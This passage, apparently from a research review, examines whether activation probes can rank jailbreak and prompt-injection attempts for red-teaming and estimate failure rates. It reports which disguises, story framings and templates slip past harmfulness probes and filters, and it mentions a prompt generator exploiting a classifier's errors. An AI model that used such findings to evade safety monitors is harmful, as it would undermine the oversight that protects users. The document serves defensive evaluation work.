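*Measuring the Wrong Thing* reports a more encouraging result for one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tried 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both plain and disguised, using five kinds of disguise. The disguises raised the number of harmful responses from 5 to 27. The researchers recorded attention weights, which set how much one token draws on another, instead of activations. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt to a fixed position near its start.

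A score trained on this data to detect harmfulness had an AUROC of only 0.220 at separating the 27 successes from the 73 failures. A score trained on the outcomes reached 0.930 on requests it had not been trained on. A baseline that used the success rate of each kind of disguise reached about 0.77. The attention data therefore contained information about individual prompts beyond the kind of disguise they used.

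The outcome-trained score still reached an AUROC of 0.875 on a kind of disguise missing from its training data. That is far better than the results of Kirch and colleagues would suggest, but the evidence is limited. There were only 27 successes, and 21 of them came from two of the five disguises, with two from each of the other three. A second judge accepted only 14 of the 27. On more varied prompts from WildJailbreak, the AUROC in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* fell to 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a word-frequency classifier.

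A tester without outcome labels could not rely on reversing the harmfulness score. Reversing it would turn 0.220 into 0.780 in this case, but on a Mistral model it would have reached only 0.51, about the same as guessing, and on seven stronger attacks against Llama it would have ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. The reversed score would also put harmless prompts at the top of the list.

The probability of a refusal is a better baseline that needs no labels. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.764 for predicting refusal in Llama 3.2 3B from the probability that the response begins with "I can't". The validation sample was balanced between refusals and compliance, and it was drawn from prompts that included harmless ones. The AUROC for predicting which attacks succeed could be quite different, but a tester should compute this baseline before collecting any labels.

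Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to process, gives another direct test. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained one probe to detect whether a prompt contained an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it. For each attention head (one of the units that compute attention in a layer), it measured how much the last token attended to the developer's instructions compared with the supplied text. On Qwen3 8B, the detection probe typically used about 10 heads, and the prediction probe used 100 to 300. The two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, so a prompt's score on one reveals little about its score on the other.

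Qin and colleagues tried 500 attacks on Qwen3 8B under each of six versions of the developer's instructions, with the model classifying the sentiment of a text. The injection detector flagged every attack, so it could not have ranked them at all. Adding the second probe gave these results on the four versions where some attacks worked, calculated from the reported error rates:

| Attacks that worked | Attacks flagged | Success rate among flagged attacks |
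|---|---|---|
| 265 of 500 (53%) | 267 | 92% |
| 178 of 500 (36%) | 210 | 81% |
| 50 of 500 (10%) | 72 | 61% |
| 43 of 500 (9%) | 76 | 45% |

The success rate among flagged attacks fell with the base rate, as the formula predicts, but in the last row it was still five times the base rate. On the other two versions, no attack worked and the probes flagged only one prompt in 1,000. Success was easy to define because a fixed rule could check whether the model had followed the hidden instruction. Predicting whether a judge will find a long answer harmful is probably harder.

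All three groups used open-weight models, mostly small ones. Their results may not carry over to the best-defended closed models.

### Probes that guard deployed models

Developers use probes to catch dangerous requests, so they have tested them on much larger models. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using attacks, ordinary prompts and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, some in multi-turn conversations. The training data contained no very long prompts and no jailbreaks. The table shows the share of attacks that three classifiers missed. The "best probe design" in the table is the one they selected for further experiments, which combines attention with rolling windows.

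| Type of attack | In the training data? | Best probe design | Linear probe, mean pooling | Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | 26% | 63% | 14% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Published jailbreaks | No | 2% | 70% | 9% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | No | 42% | 48% | 21% |

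The selected probe did well on published jailbreaks without having trained on any, so probes can generalise to some unfamiliar attacks. It did much worse on the stories, which a language model had written to hide a harmful request, and missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues had used another model to check that the responses to these stories were harmful, so the set contains successful attacks but no failed ones for comparison. The high miss rate could therefore come from the disguise alone, but it is another sign that effective attacks can score low on a harmfulness probe.

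*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system uses a linear probe that reads all the model's layers and monitors the response as the model writes it. Anthropic trained the probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work was not used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Text-based classifiers' errors overlapped more with each other than with the probe's, which suggests that the activations added information.

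Google and Anthropic both use a probe that takes little compute to decide which cases get a check that takes more. In the Gemini experiments, sending the 8% of cases where the probe's result was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either one alone. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system marked 0.05% for refusal. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also combines probes with monitors that take more compute, using Llama 3.3 70B. Its probes are designed to detect high-stakes conversations, whether or not anyone is attacking the model.

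A red team also uses an easily computed score to decide which prompts get a more resource-intensive test. But a score that filters harmful requests well may still rank the team's prompts poorly, because even a perfect detector of harmful requests would give nearly every prompt in the pool the same high score.

Choosing prompts with an imperfect detector can be worse than choosing them at random. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, a harmfulness filter with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 31 of the 73 failed attacks and only 4 of the 27 successful ones. A tester who ran the 35 flagged attacks first would have succeeded with 11% of them, compared with 27% for random choice. Anthropic's probe also has the advantage of reading the response, which doesn't exist yet when a tester ranks prompts.

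Detection is also harder when the probe must keep false alarms very rare. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on harmful and harmless prompts and tested it on the twelve attack families. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 across four models, but at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 19% to 42% of the attacks. It missed every attack in one family on all four models, although a simple measure of the text's improbability caught the entire family on three of them. A probe that predicts which prompts will succeed could have a similar AUROC and perform just as poorly among its highest-scoring prompts.

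### Separate mechanisms or narrow training data?

Kirch and colleagues conclude from their held-out tests that different attack methods exploit different features of a model. If so, a probe trained on old attacks will be little help in predicting which prompts from a new one succeed, and testers will need fresh labels for every attack family. The training data may instead have had too little variety for the probe to learn what successful attacks have in common. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not capture.

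Some evidence favours separate mechanisms for different kinds of jailbreak. Chua and colleagues found that three kinds of successful jailbreak had different combinations of harmfulness and refusal signals. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a detector that compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts. When they replaced 200 of these with examples of a family the detector had been missing on Llama 3, its detection rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change also lowered detection of the target family, and the average for the others fell from 47% to 10%. If all the families shared one signal, adding examples of one should have improved detection of the others. But this detector works differently from a probe, and it was detecting attacks rather than predicting which would succeed.

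*Measuring the Wrong Thing*, however, reports an AUROC of 0.875 for an unfamiliar disguise, which would be hard to explain if every kind of attack worked differently. The five disguises may have been more alike than Kirch's methods.

Probes can also fail on new attacks because they read the wrong part of the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained harmfulness probes on plain prompts for three models. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of similar requests inside jailbreak templates. In every missed prompt where Doda could locate the original request, the probe gave a high score at the request's own tokens, and the score had dropped by the end of the prompt. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless test prompt. A different classifier, trained on the same plain prompts, tracked how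 the activations changed from token to token. It caught 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks, with fewer false alarms than the original probes. The activations therefore contained information that the original probes missed, although it was about harmfulness and might not predict which prompts succeed.

New attack methods don't always produce activations that differ clearly from those of known methods. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the activations from a series of attack prompts lay from those of each known method, and raised an alarm when no known method could explain the recent prompts. One version of the alarm detected 46% of new sources and another detected 65%. A tester could use a similar alarm to find prompts for which the probe's scores should be trusted less. But attacks from a source that raises no alarm may still succeed for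 different reasons from the known attacks they resemble.

Both explanations could be partly right. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model complying, and Arditi and colleagues could suppress or induce refusal in 13 models by changing activations along a single direction. Different attacks may therefore share a final step inside the model, even if their earlier steps differ. A probe that had learned to detect the shared step might still work on a new kind of attack, where a probe that had learned only the earlier steps would fail.

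Researchers could separate the two explanations by training probes on more and more attack families, keeping the total number of training prompts constant, and testing each probe on a family left out of its training. They should measure AUROC within that family, so that a shift in all its scores does not count as a bad ranking. They would also need a probe trained on that family alone, to show how predictable its outcomes are. If narrow data is the problem, AUROC on the left-out family should rise towards that probe's AUROC as the number of training families grows. If each family has its own mechanism, it should stay near 0.5. The experiment would need more prompts than Kirch and colleagues collected, because a method that works 4% of the time produces only 12 successes from 300 requests.

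## How much testing does ranking save, and which failures does it miss?

Suppose a tester has 10,000 adversarial prompts, 200 of which would succeed, and can run and grade only 500. Testing 500 at random finds about 10 successes. If a ranking puts 40% of the successes in its top 500, the tester finds 80, which would take about 4,000 random tests. The net saving depends on how much work it takes to score all 10,000 prompts. The 80 successes could also all come from a few weaknesses that the tester already knew about.

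### The break-even point

Let $c$ be the cost of scoring one prompt, as a fraction of the cost of a full test (generating the response and judging it). Ranking then costs as much as $10{,}000c + 500$ tests. Random testing costs 4,000 for the same 80 successes, so ranking pays if $c$ is below 0.35. For a pool of $N$ prompts, a budget of $B$ tests, and a ranking that puts a share $r$ of the successes in the top $B$, the condition is

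$$cN + B < rN, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < r - \frac{B}{N}$$

The number of tests saved depends on the share of successful prompts that the ranking places in the top 500, not on how many prompts would succeed overall. Even if only 20 of the 10,000 prompts would succeed and the ranking put 8 of them in the top 500, a random search would still need 4,000 tests on average to find 8. But if only 5% of the successes reach the top 500, the ranking saves no tests. The top 500 are 5% of the pool, so 500 prompts chosen at random would contain just as many successes on average, and the tester gains nothing from scoring all 10,000.

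Training the probe takes extra tests, but these also find some successes. If the tester first runs 500 random prompts to get labels, about 10 will succeed. The ranking then finds 40% of the remaining 190, bringing the total to 86. Finding that many by random testing would take 4,300 tests, so the limit on $c$ falls only from 0.35 to 0.33.

These limits are tighter for a tester with a fixed amount of computing time. At $c = 0.05$, scoring the whole pool takes as much computation as 500 tests, which may be all the tester can run. In that case, it makes sense to score only part of the pool.

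For ordinary chats, $c$ is usually low enough. If the prompt is 200 tokens, the response is 600, and a judge as large as the target model reads both, a full test processes 1,600 tokens and a score only 200, so $c$ is about 0.13. Measured in time, $c$ is even lower, because writing the response is slower than reading the prompt. With a long document, such as a 20,000-token prompt and a 300-token response, a full test processes 40,600 tokens and a score 20,000, so $c$ is about 0.49. That is too high for a ranking that finds 40% of the successes, but stopping at a middle layer would roughly halve $c$ and make ranking worthwhile. If the judge reads only the response in that case, $c$ is close to 1, and stopping halfway lowers it only to about 0.49, which is still too high.

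A model that answers a prompt it has just scored can reuse the saved results of the scoring pass, as in the filter for small models that *GUARD-SLM* (2026) describes. This saves little when ranking prompts, because the tester runs only 500 of the 10,000 scored prompts. Reuse can therefore save at most a twentieth of the scoring computation.

Ranking is more useful for long agent runs because each test takes much more compute, while scoring a prompt takes the same amount. If an agent processes 200,000 tokens over dozens of steps and the starting prompt is 2,000 tokens, $c$ is about 0.01, even without counting the judge's work. Even a poor ranking can then save compute. If the top 500 prompts contain 10% of the successes, the tester can find them in 500 runs instead of 1,000 random ones. Scoring the pool takes as much compute as 100 runs, so the net saving is 400 runs. The ranking may well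 be poor, since the starting prompt doesn't contain what the agent will come across halfway through its task.

Some ranking methods take more work than the tests. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a language model ranked 30 attack methods for each harmful request, based on their descriptions. Against GPT-5.2, the ranking used about 11,900 tokens per request, while the attacks used about 3,400. The gap in computation was smaller, because about 90% of the ranking model's input came from a cache. A probe avoids this problem because, after the one forward pass, it only computes a weighted sum.

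### What a tester can save without activations

Broadwater and Broadwater measured savings directly, with a ranking based only on the text of the prompts. They trained a classifier on the results of their first run, with five responses per prompt, and used it to rank the 4,923 prompts that had drawn only safe responses from Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifier's inputs were a text embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) and simple features such as length and punctuation. To score each prompt, they used a classifier trained without any prompts that shared its underlying intent. The run with 150 responses per prompt then showed which of the ranked prompts could fail.

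The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed. A random search would have needed about 1,250 prompts instead of 493 to find as many, so the ranking saved roughly 114,000 responses. For Gemma 3n E4B, which failed far less often, the top tenth contained 18.7% of the failures.

| Ranking method | Failures in the top tenth, compared with random choice: Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
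| Longest prompt first | 0.82 times | 1.64 times |
| Logistic regression on text | 1.63 times | 1.54 times |
| Similarity to the five nearest known failures | 2.40 times | 1.68 times |
| Main classifier (boosted decision trees) | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |

Measuring how close a prompt was to known failures worked nearly as well as the best classifier, and better than logistic regression. A researcher who compared a linear probe only with logistic regression on text could easily overestimate how much the activations help. These prompts were mostly plain harmful requests, so the figures may differ for jailbreaks.

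For jailbreaks, ranking attack methods by their past success rates can be hard to beat. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* allowed up to five attack methods on each of 100 harmful requests to GPT-5.2. Trying the methods in random order produced at least one success on 19% of the requests. Trying them in order of their success rates on 50 other requests raised this to 77%. This ranking required no classifier or access to the model's internals. A probe that mostly recognises which method a prompt uses would add nothing to it.

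### The 2025 prototype

The strongest claim that using activations reduces testing comes from a prototype that devinajain595196 described after the 2025 Women in AI Safety Hackathon. The prototype gets features of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct through an online interface from Goodfire, an interpretability company that extracts them with sparse autoencoders. Goodfire says its autoencoder for this model uses activations from layer 50 and has about 121 features active at a time.

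The hackathon team collected features for 1,034 successful jailbreaks from JailbreakBench and 2,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, then trained a small neural network to tell the two groups apart. On validation data, the network classified 87.6% of examples correctly. It caught 89.2% of the jailbreaks, and 84.3% of the examples it flagged were jailbreaks. These three figures are consistent only if about 45% of the validation examples were jailbreaks, compared with 34% of the full dataset. A dashboard showed the network's output as the probability that an attack would succeed.

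The training set contained only successful attacks and harmless examples, so it couldn't have taught the network to predict which attacks would work. The network could have separated the two groups using anything that distinguishes jailbreaks from ordinary chat, such as role-play, odd formatting or harmful topics. Failed jailbreaks have most of these properties too, so the network, like Zhou and colleagues' coverage rule, could flag nearly every prompt in a red team's pool without favouring the ones that work.

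The label "successful" is also doubtful for this model. JailbreakBench came out before Llama 3.3, so most of its recorded successes were probably against older models. The post doesn't describe rerunning the jailbreaks on Llama 3.3.

*Mech Interp Red Teaming* (sofasogood), a repository that appears to hold the prototype's code, says the classifier was trained on "successful and unsuccessful red team attacks". If that is accurate, the main objection is much weaker, but the phrase may be a loose description of the ordinary conversations. The repository also says the features come from the model's responses, and the post's data sample includes an assistant reply. If so, a tester would have to generate each response before scoring it, and ranking would save only the judging.

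Based on 15 prompts, the team reported that the dashboard cut the number of attempts needed to develop a working attack to about a fifth. The team acknowledged that its estimates with and without the dashboard are "not directly comparable", since nobody worked on the same 15 prompts without it. Some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and some testers are more skilled, so a difference in either the prompts or the testers could produce a large gap.

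A matched control would give the same requests to testers of similar skill who had no dashboard. A third group could use a dashboard with shuffled scores, because any tool that makes people reconsider their wording might help. Even then, the experiment would measure how quickly people improve a prompt, not how many successes a ranking puts at the top of a fixed pool.

The post acknowledges much of this. Red-teamers the team consulted warned that the tool might overfit to known attacks and give false confidence. The team suggested rules about who could use the tool and a larger trial with over 10,000 prompts in more than 20 categories of harm. The earlier hackathon project in *Apart Research* used Goodfire's tools on a smaller Llama model and did compare successful with failed attacks, but it didn't report how much testing this would save.

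### A fair trial

A fair trial would compare several orders of the same pool and count the successes each one finds:

- Every order gets the same budget. Scoring the pool and collecting the training labels count towards it.
- One order is random, and the researchers repeat it many times. At a base rate of 2%, 500 random tests usually find between 4 and 16 successes, so a single random run is a poor yardstick.
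- Another is the probe's ranking in reverse, which should do worse than random. If the bottom of the list contains as many successes as the top, the probe may only be picking out unusual prompts.
- A text-only classifier trained on the same labels shows whether the activations add anything.
- Another order uses the model's own output probabilities, such as the chance that it opens with a refusal.
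- The researchers repeat the whole trial with several random seeds, which change the training sample, the probe's starting point and the model's responses.

The prompts should also include requests and attack families absent from the probe's training data. The researchers can run the whole pool once, record every outcome, and use that record to evaluate any order without running the model again.

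No published study of red-team prompts appears to meet all these conditions. Researchers who trained probes on attack outcomes mostly reported accuracy or AUROC, which don't show how many attacks succeed within a testing budget. Zhou and colleagues compared coverage-guided with random selection of jailbreaks, but apparently in a single run.

Asgari and colleagues ran the study closest in design to a test of activation ranking in red-teaming. They gave every method the same budgets, from 50 to 800 tests, included random choice, repeated each selection 30 times, and compared activation-based scores with output probabilities. But their models classified computer code, so a failure was a wrong label. Broadwater and Broadwater compared text-based rankings with random choice on harmful prompts, but didn't use activations. The saving from activation ranking in red-teaming is therefore still a guess,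 and the 40% in the worked example is an assumption.

### Unfamiliar attacks and new defences

A ranking can find many successes overall and still miss a family of attacks. Suppose 160 of the 200 successes use techniques from the probe's training data and 40 use a new one. If the top 500 contains 78 of the first group and 2 of the second, the tester finds 80 successes. Random testing would have found 8 and 2, so the ranking didn't help with the new technique. Probes in the study by Kirch and colleagues often did worse than guessing on methods absent from their training, so the tester might find even fewer than 2.

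A ranking can also go out of date while the attacks stay the same. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* kept its order of attack methods fixed and put a safety filter, LlamaGuard, around GPT-5.2. The share of requests where at least one of five attempts succeeded fell from 77% to 19%. Some of that drop came from the filter blocking attacks, but the order had also become wrong. The top-ranked method was no longer among the ten best, and the seventh-ranked method had become the best. A probe that reads only the target model's activations would miss this change too, because it doesn't measure what an outside filter will block.

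### Near-duplicates at the top

Similar prompts have similar activations, so they get similar scores. If one prompt scores high, a hundred paraphrases of it probably will too, and they can use up much of the testing budget.

Automatic generators make this worse by producing many copies. Casper and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts that would make GPT-3 produce false statements, rewarding it for each apparent success. Without an extra reward for variety, it wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave their generator many different goals. This made its prompts look varied by the usual measures, but they still often relied on a small set of tactics.

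The number of successes is therefore a poor measure of what a tester has learned. *RedTopic* (2025) proposes judging red-teaming partly by how many topics the successful prompts cover within a limited budget. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, suggest counting failures only up to a cap for each kind of weakness:

$$U = \sum_{k} \min(n_k, m)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of failures of kind $k$, and $m$ is the cap. With a cap of 5, a tester who finds 80 failures from three weaknesses, split 60, 15 and 5, scores 15. A tester who finds 40 failures, four from each of ten weaknesses, scores 40 and gives the developer much more to fix.

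### Prompts written to score well

The highest scores in any pool are partly luck. If half the variation in scores comes from real differences between prompts and half from error, then on average half of a top prompt's lead over a typical prompt is error. For a fixed pool, the only effect is that the top prompts are somewhat worse than they look.

The problem gets much worse when a program writes new prompts to raise the probe's score. The program will find the easiest way to raise it, which may be to exploit an error in the probe. If so, each round of rewriting raises the scores without making the prompts more effective.

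Casper and colleagues saw this happen with a classifier that judged GPT-3's responses. They first trained it on an existing dataset of true and false claims. It labelled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, and 95% of its responses to the generated prompts. But those responses were not particularly likely to be untrue. Many were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, and the classifier had not been trained to handle such text.

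The researchers then trained a classifier on 20,000 statements from GPT-3, which people had labelled as true, false or neither by common knowledge. After they trained the prompt generator against this classifier, the share of responses labelled false rose from 30% to 74%. The responses were mostly about politics, on subjects that often attract misinformation. The improvement was real but hard to measure, because the same classifier was used to train the generator and to calculate the 74%.

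A probe on activations could fail in the same way. The best protection is to measure success by the judge's verdict, never by the probe's score. A tester can also run a random sample of the generated prompts each round. If their scores rise but their success rate doesn't, the generator is exploiting the probe's errors, and the tester should add the failed prompts to the probe's training data, labeled as failures.

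### Choosing varied prompts

Testers can reduce near-duplicates by grouping prompts by their activations and limiting how many they take from each group. Casper and colleagues used an early version of this in 2023 to choose which of a model's outputs people should examine. They generated 80,000 sentences with GPT-2-xl and took the activation at each sentence's last token in the last layer. They divided these activations into clusters with k-means, which places a set number of centres and assigns each item to the nearest one. Drawing equally from every cluster kept the most common kinds of sentence from dominating the sample.

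A tester can apply the same idea to a ranking by clustering, say, the top 2,000 prompts and taking the highest-ranked few from each cluster. This adds almost no work because the activations are already available. It isn't clear how much it helps, because Casper and colleagues designed their experiments to test the generator's reward for variety, not the clustering.

Clusters may also group prompts by topic instead of by the weakness they exploit. A role-play attack about drugs and the same attack about weapons could fall into different clusters even though both exploit the same weakness. Huang and colleagues address this by clustering failures on both the question and a description of the model's error. A red team can do that only after testing, so it is more useful for planning the next round than the first. Beutel and colleagues reward their generator specifically for changing its style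 or tactics.

### Exploiting and exploring

A tester who runs only the highest-scoring prompts will never find out where the probe is wrong about the rest. If the probe gives a new family of prompts low scores, nobody tests that family, so retraining has no new labels to correct the scores and the family stays at the bottom of the ranking. Testers therefore also need to run some prompts that the ranking would leave out.

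*ProbeLLM* uses a standard rule for this trade-off in its search for questions that models answer wrongly. Applied to attack families, the rule gives each family the value

$$\frac{\text{successes}}{n} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{all tests so far})}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tests that family has had, and $\beta$ sets how much to value exploration. The next test goes to the family with the highest value. Suppose family A has had 90 tests with 18 successes and family B has had 10 tests with one success, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A's value is 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31, and B's is 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44, so B comes next despite its lower success rate. If B's next eight tests all fail, its value drops just below A's, and the tester goes back to A.

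The right share of tests to use for broad exploration varies a lot, even for one model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, Huang and colleagues' program used 36% of its tests this way when it started from one benchmark and 76% when it started from another.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tested a different rule, Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each attack method, draws a random value from each range, and tries the methods with the highest values first. Methods with few tests have wide ranges, so they sometimes come first. Each result narrows or shifts the method's range. Starting with no past results, Thompson sampling succeeded on 64% of the requests to GPT-5.2 within five attempts, compared with 19% for random order. When the LlamaGuard filter had made the old order wrong, Thompson sampling raised success from 19% to 25%. A similar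 feedback rule that also used a language model's advice about each request raised it to 35%.

But exploring can reduce early success when the old order is still right. Under Thompson sampling, first-attempt success fell from 59% to 50% on Gemma-4-26B and from 92% to 86% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Success within five attempts also varied by 2 to 8 percentage points depending on which of five orders the same requests came in, which is another reason for a fair trial to use several seeds.

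Besides testing prompts at random, a tester can explore by picking those for which the probe's predictions are least certain, since their labels should improve the probe most. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes this method for a related task, sorting attack prompts by technique. The researchers labelled a small random sample, trained a logistic regression, and then repeatedly labelled the prompt closest to the boundary between yes and no. Between 100 and 200 labels per technique were enough for their purposes. When a technique was too rare to appear in a random sample, they sometimes searched for prompts that resembled a chosen example.

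*MultiBreak* retrains its prompt generator on prompts that reliably succeed and on prompts where several target models and judges disagree.

Uncertainty is usually measured by how close a prompt's score is to 0.5, which works badly when successes are rare. In a pool where 2% of prompts succeed, a well-calibrated score of 0.5 is exceptionally high, so the tester was mostly going to run those prompts anyway. A better approach is to train several probes on different parts of the labelled data and choose prompts that some probes rank high and others rank low. These may include unfamiliar attacks, because the training data doesn't determine how to score them. However, the probes could also all be wrong about an attack in the same way, and this method would then miss it.

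### Splitting 500 tests

Consider again the pool with 160 successes from known families and 40 from a new one. Suppose the new family has 500 prompts in the pool, so 8% of them work. Spending the whole budget on the top of the list finds 78 known successes and 2 new ones. The tester could instead run 300 tests, retrain the probe, and then run the other 200:

| Round | Which prompts | Tests | Known successes | New successes |
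|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top of the ranking | 200 | 40 | 1 |
| 1 | Several probes disagree | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Random | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Top of the new ranking | 140 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | The new family | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 500 | 62 | 8 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that half of the prompts on which the probes disagree belong to the new family, and that retraining doesn't improve the ranking of known attacks. They are also based on the assumption that retraining on the first three new successes doesn't help the probe predict which other prompts in that family will work, so the last 60 tests succeed at the family's ordinary rate of 8%. If retraining raised the success rate of those tests to 20%, they would find 12 successes instead of 5.

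Under the cautious assumptions, the tester finds 70 successes instead of 80, but 8 of them come from the new family instead of 2. That is probably a better result, because the developer learns more from the first few examples of a new weakness than from yet another example of a known one.

The 50 random tests add almost nothing directly, because they would include only two or three prompts from the new family, with about a one in five chance that at least one succeeds. Most of the benefit comes from the prompts on which the probes disagree, so the plan depends on the new family appearing there. If it doesn't, the tester has to rely on the random tests, which are the only ones chosen without the probe. A tester who has reason to expect new kinds of attack, for example because the pool includes prompts from a new generator, should give random tests a larger share of the budget.

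## Can a failure rate be estimated from prompts chosen by a ranking?

A tester can estimate a pool's failure rate from a ranked sample if every prompt in the pool had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The tester then gives more weight to failures from prompts that were less likely to be selected.

### Why the raw rate misleads

Suppose a probe splits a pool of 10,000 prompts into 1,000 high-scoring ones, of which 10% would succeed, and 9,000 low-scoring ones, of which 0.1% would. The pool contains 100 + 9 = 109 successes, so the true rate is 1.09%. A tester who runs 400 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring prompts should find about 40 successes. That is 8% of the 500 tests, more than seven times the true rate. A better probe would raise this measured rate further, so it could rise from one model version to the next even if the model had become safer.

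To recover the true rate, the tester weights each group's success rate by the group's share of the pool:

$$0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% = 1.09\%$$

This is correct on average, but a single round of testing will rarely give 1.09%. About nine times in ten, none of the 100 low-scoring prompts tested will succeed, and the estimate will be about 1.0%. If one succeeds, the estimate will be about 1.9%, because that prompt represents 90.

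Even with no successes in 100 tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the low-scoring group contains at most about 265 successes. If it did contain 265, adding the 100 in the high-scoring group would make the true rate 3.65%. The high-scoring group, where the tester ran 400 of 1,000 prompts, contributes only about a seventh of the variance in the estimate.

The table shows how the split affects both goals in this pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the reweighted estimate and the true rate, in percentage points.

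| High-scoring tests | Low-scoring tests | Successes found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 (random choice) | About 450 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 250 | 250 | 25 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 100 | 40 | 0.31 |
| 459 | 41 | 46 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0 | 50 | No unbiased estimate |

An even split finds almost five times as many successes as random choice and also estimates the rate more precisely. The two goals conflict only when the tester shifts more of the tests to high-scoring prompts. Raising the number of high-scoring tests from 400 to 459 finds six more successes but makes the estimate no more precise than one from random testing.

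### Importance sampling and the top-k rule

Importance sampling extends this correction to any set of selection chances. The tester draws prompts from a distribution $q$ that favours likely successes, and multiplies each result by $p/q$, where $p$ is the chance that the prompt would have under the distribution of interest. With $y_m$ equal to 1 if test $m$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, the estimate from $M$ tests is

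$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(x_m)}{q(x_m)}\, y_m$$

If the goal is to estimate the share of prompts in a pool that would succeed, $p$ is the same for every prompt, 1/10,000 in the example. If each test has an 80% chance of going to the high-scoring group of 1,000 prompts, each prompt in that group has a $q$ of 0.8/1,000 and a weight, $p/q$, of 0.125. Each of the 9,000 low-scoring prompts has a $q$ of 0.2/9,000 and a weight of 4.5.

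Testing only the top $k$ prompts sets $q$ to zero for all the others, and then no unbiased estimate exists. Two pools could differ only in whether one prompt below the cut succeeds. The tester would see identical results from both, but their true rates would differ, so no formula can be right on average for both.

A very small chance of selection is nearly as bad as none, even though the estimate is unbiased. In the pool from the previous section, 160 successes come from known attack families and 40 from a new one. If the ranking gives each of those 40 prompts a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, the tester will miss them all in 96% of attempts and get an estimate of about 1.6%, when the true rate is 2%. In the other 4%, each selected success from the new family adds ten percentage points to the estimate.

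The usual remedy is to give every prompt a minimum chance of being tested. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) does this by mixing a small amount of uniform random choice into the selection rule. If a tenth of the 500 tests go to random prompts, no single success can add more than two percentage points to the estimated failure rate, and the tester has about a one in five chance of finding a success from the new family. The random tests that a tester reserves for finding unfamiliar attacks therefore also make the estimate more stable.

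### Estimating the rate while the ranking changes

A tester normally doesn't draw the same prompt twice, and may retrain the probe partway through, which changes every prompt's chance of selection. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) allows for both. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use it to evaluate language models. For a pool of $N$ prompts, the formula is

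$$\hat{R}_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, y_m, \qquad v_m = \frac{(M-m) + (N-M)/r_m}{N-m}$$

Here $r_m$ is the tester's probability of choosing the prompt tested at step $m$, divided by the probability of choosing it uniformly at random from the prompts still untested. If the tester chooses uniformly at random, every $r_m$ is 1 and so is every weight. With 10,000 prompts and 500 tests, the first prompt gets a weight of 0.14 if $r_1$ is 10, and 9.55 if $r_1$ is 0.1. If the tester runs the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate equals the pool's exact failure rate.

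The weights depend only on the chances of selection, which the tester sets and knows, so a poor probe makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The score can also come from a model other than the target. Berrada and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters could be used to choose tests for one with 70 billion. An outside tester could similarly rank prompts with a small open-weight model and estimate the failure rate of a closed one.

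Berrada and colleagues pick items in proportion to their expected loss, while Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use the root mean square of the loss. For a test that either succeeds or fails, the first is the estimated chance of success and the second is the square root of that chance. In the example pool, picking in proportion to the chance would send 92% of the tests to the high-scoring group, and picking by its square root would send 53%. The square root is better for estimating the rate because it comes close to the even split in the table. It also gives some protection against a probe that is overconfident about which prompts will fail.

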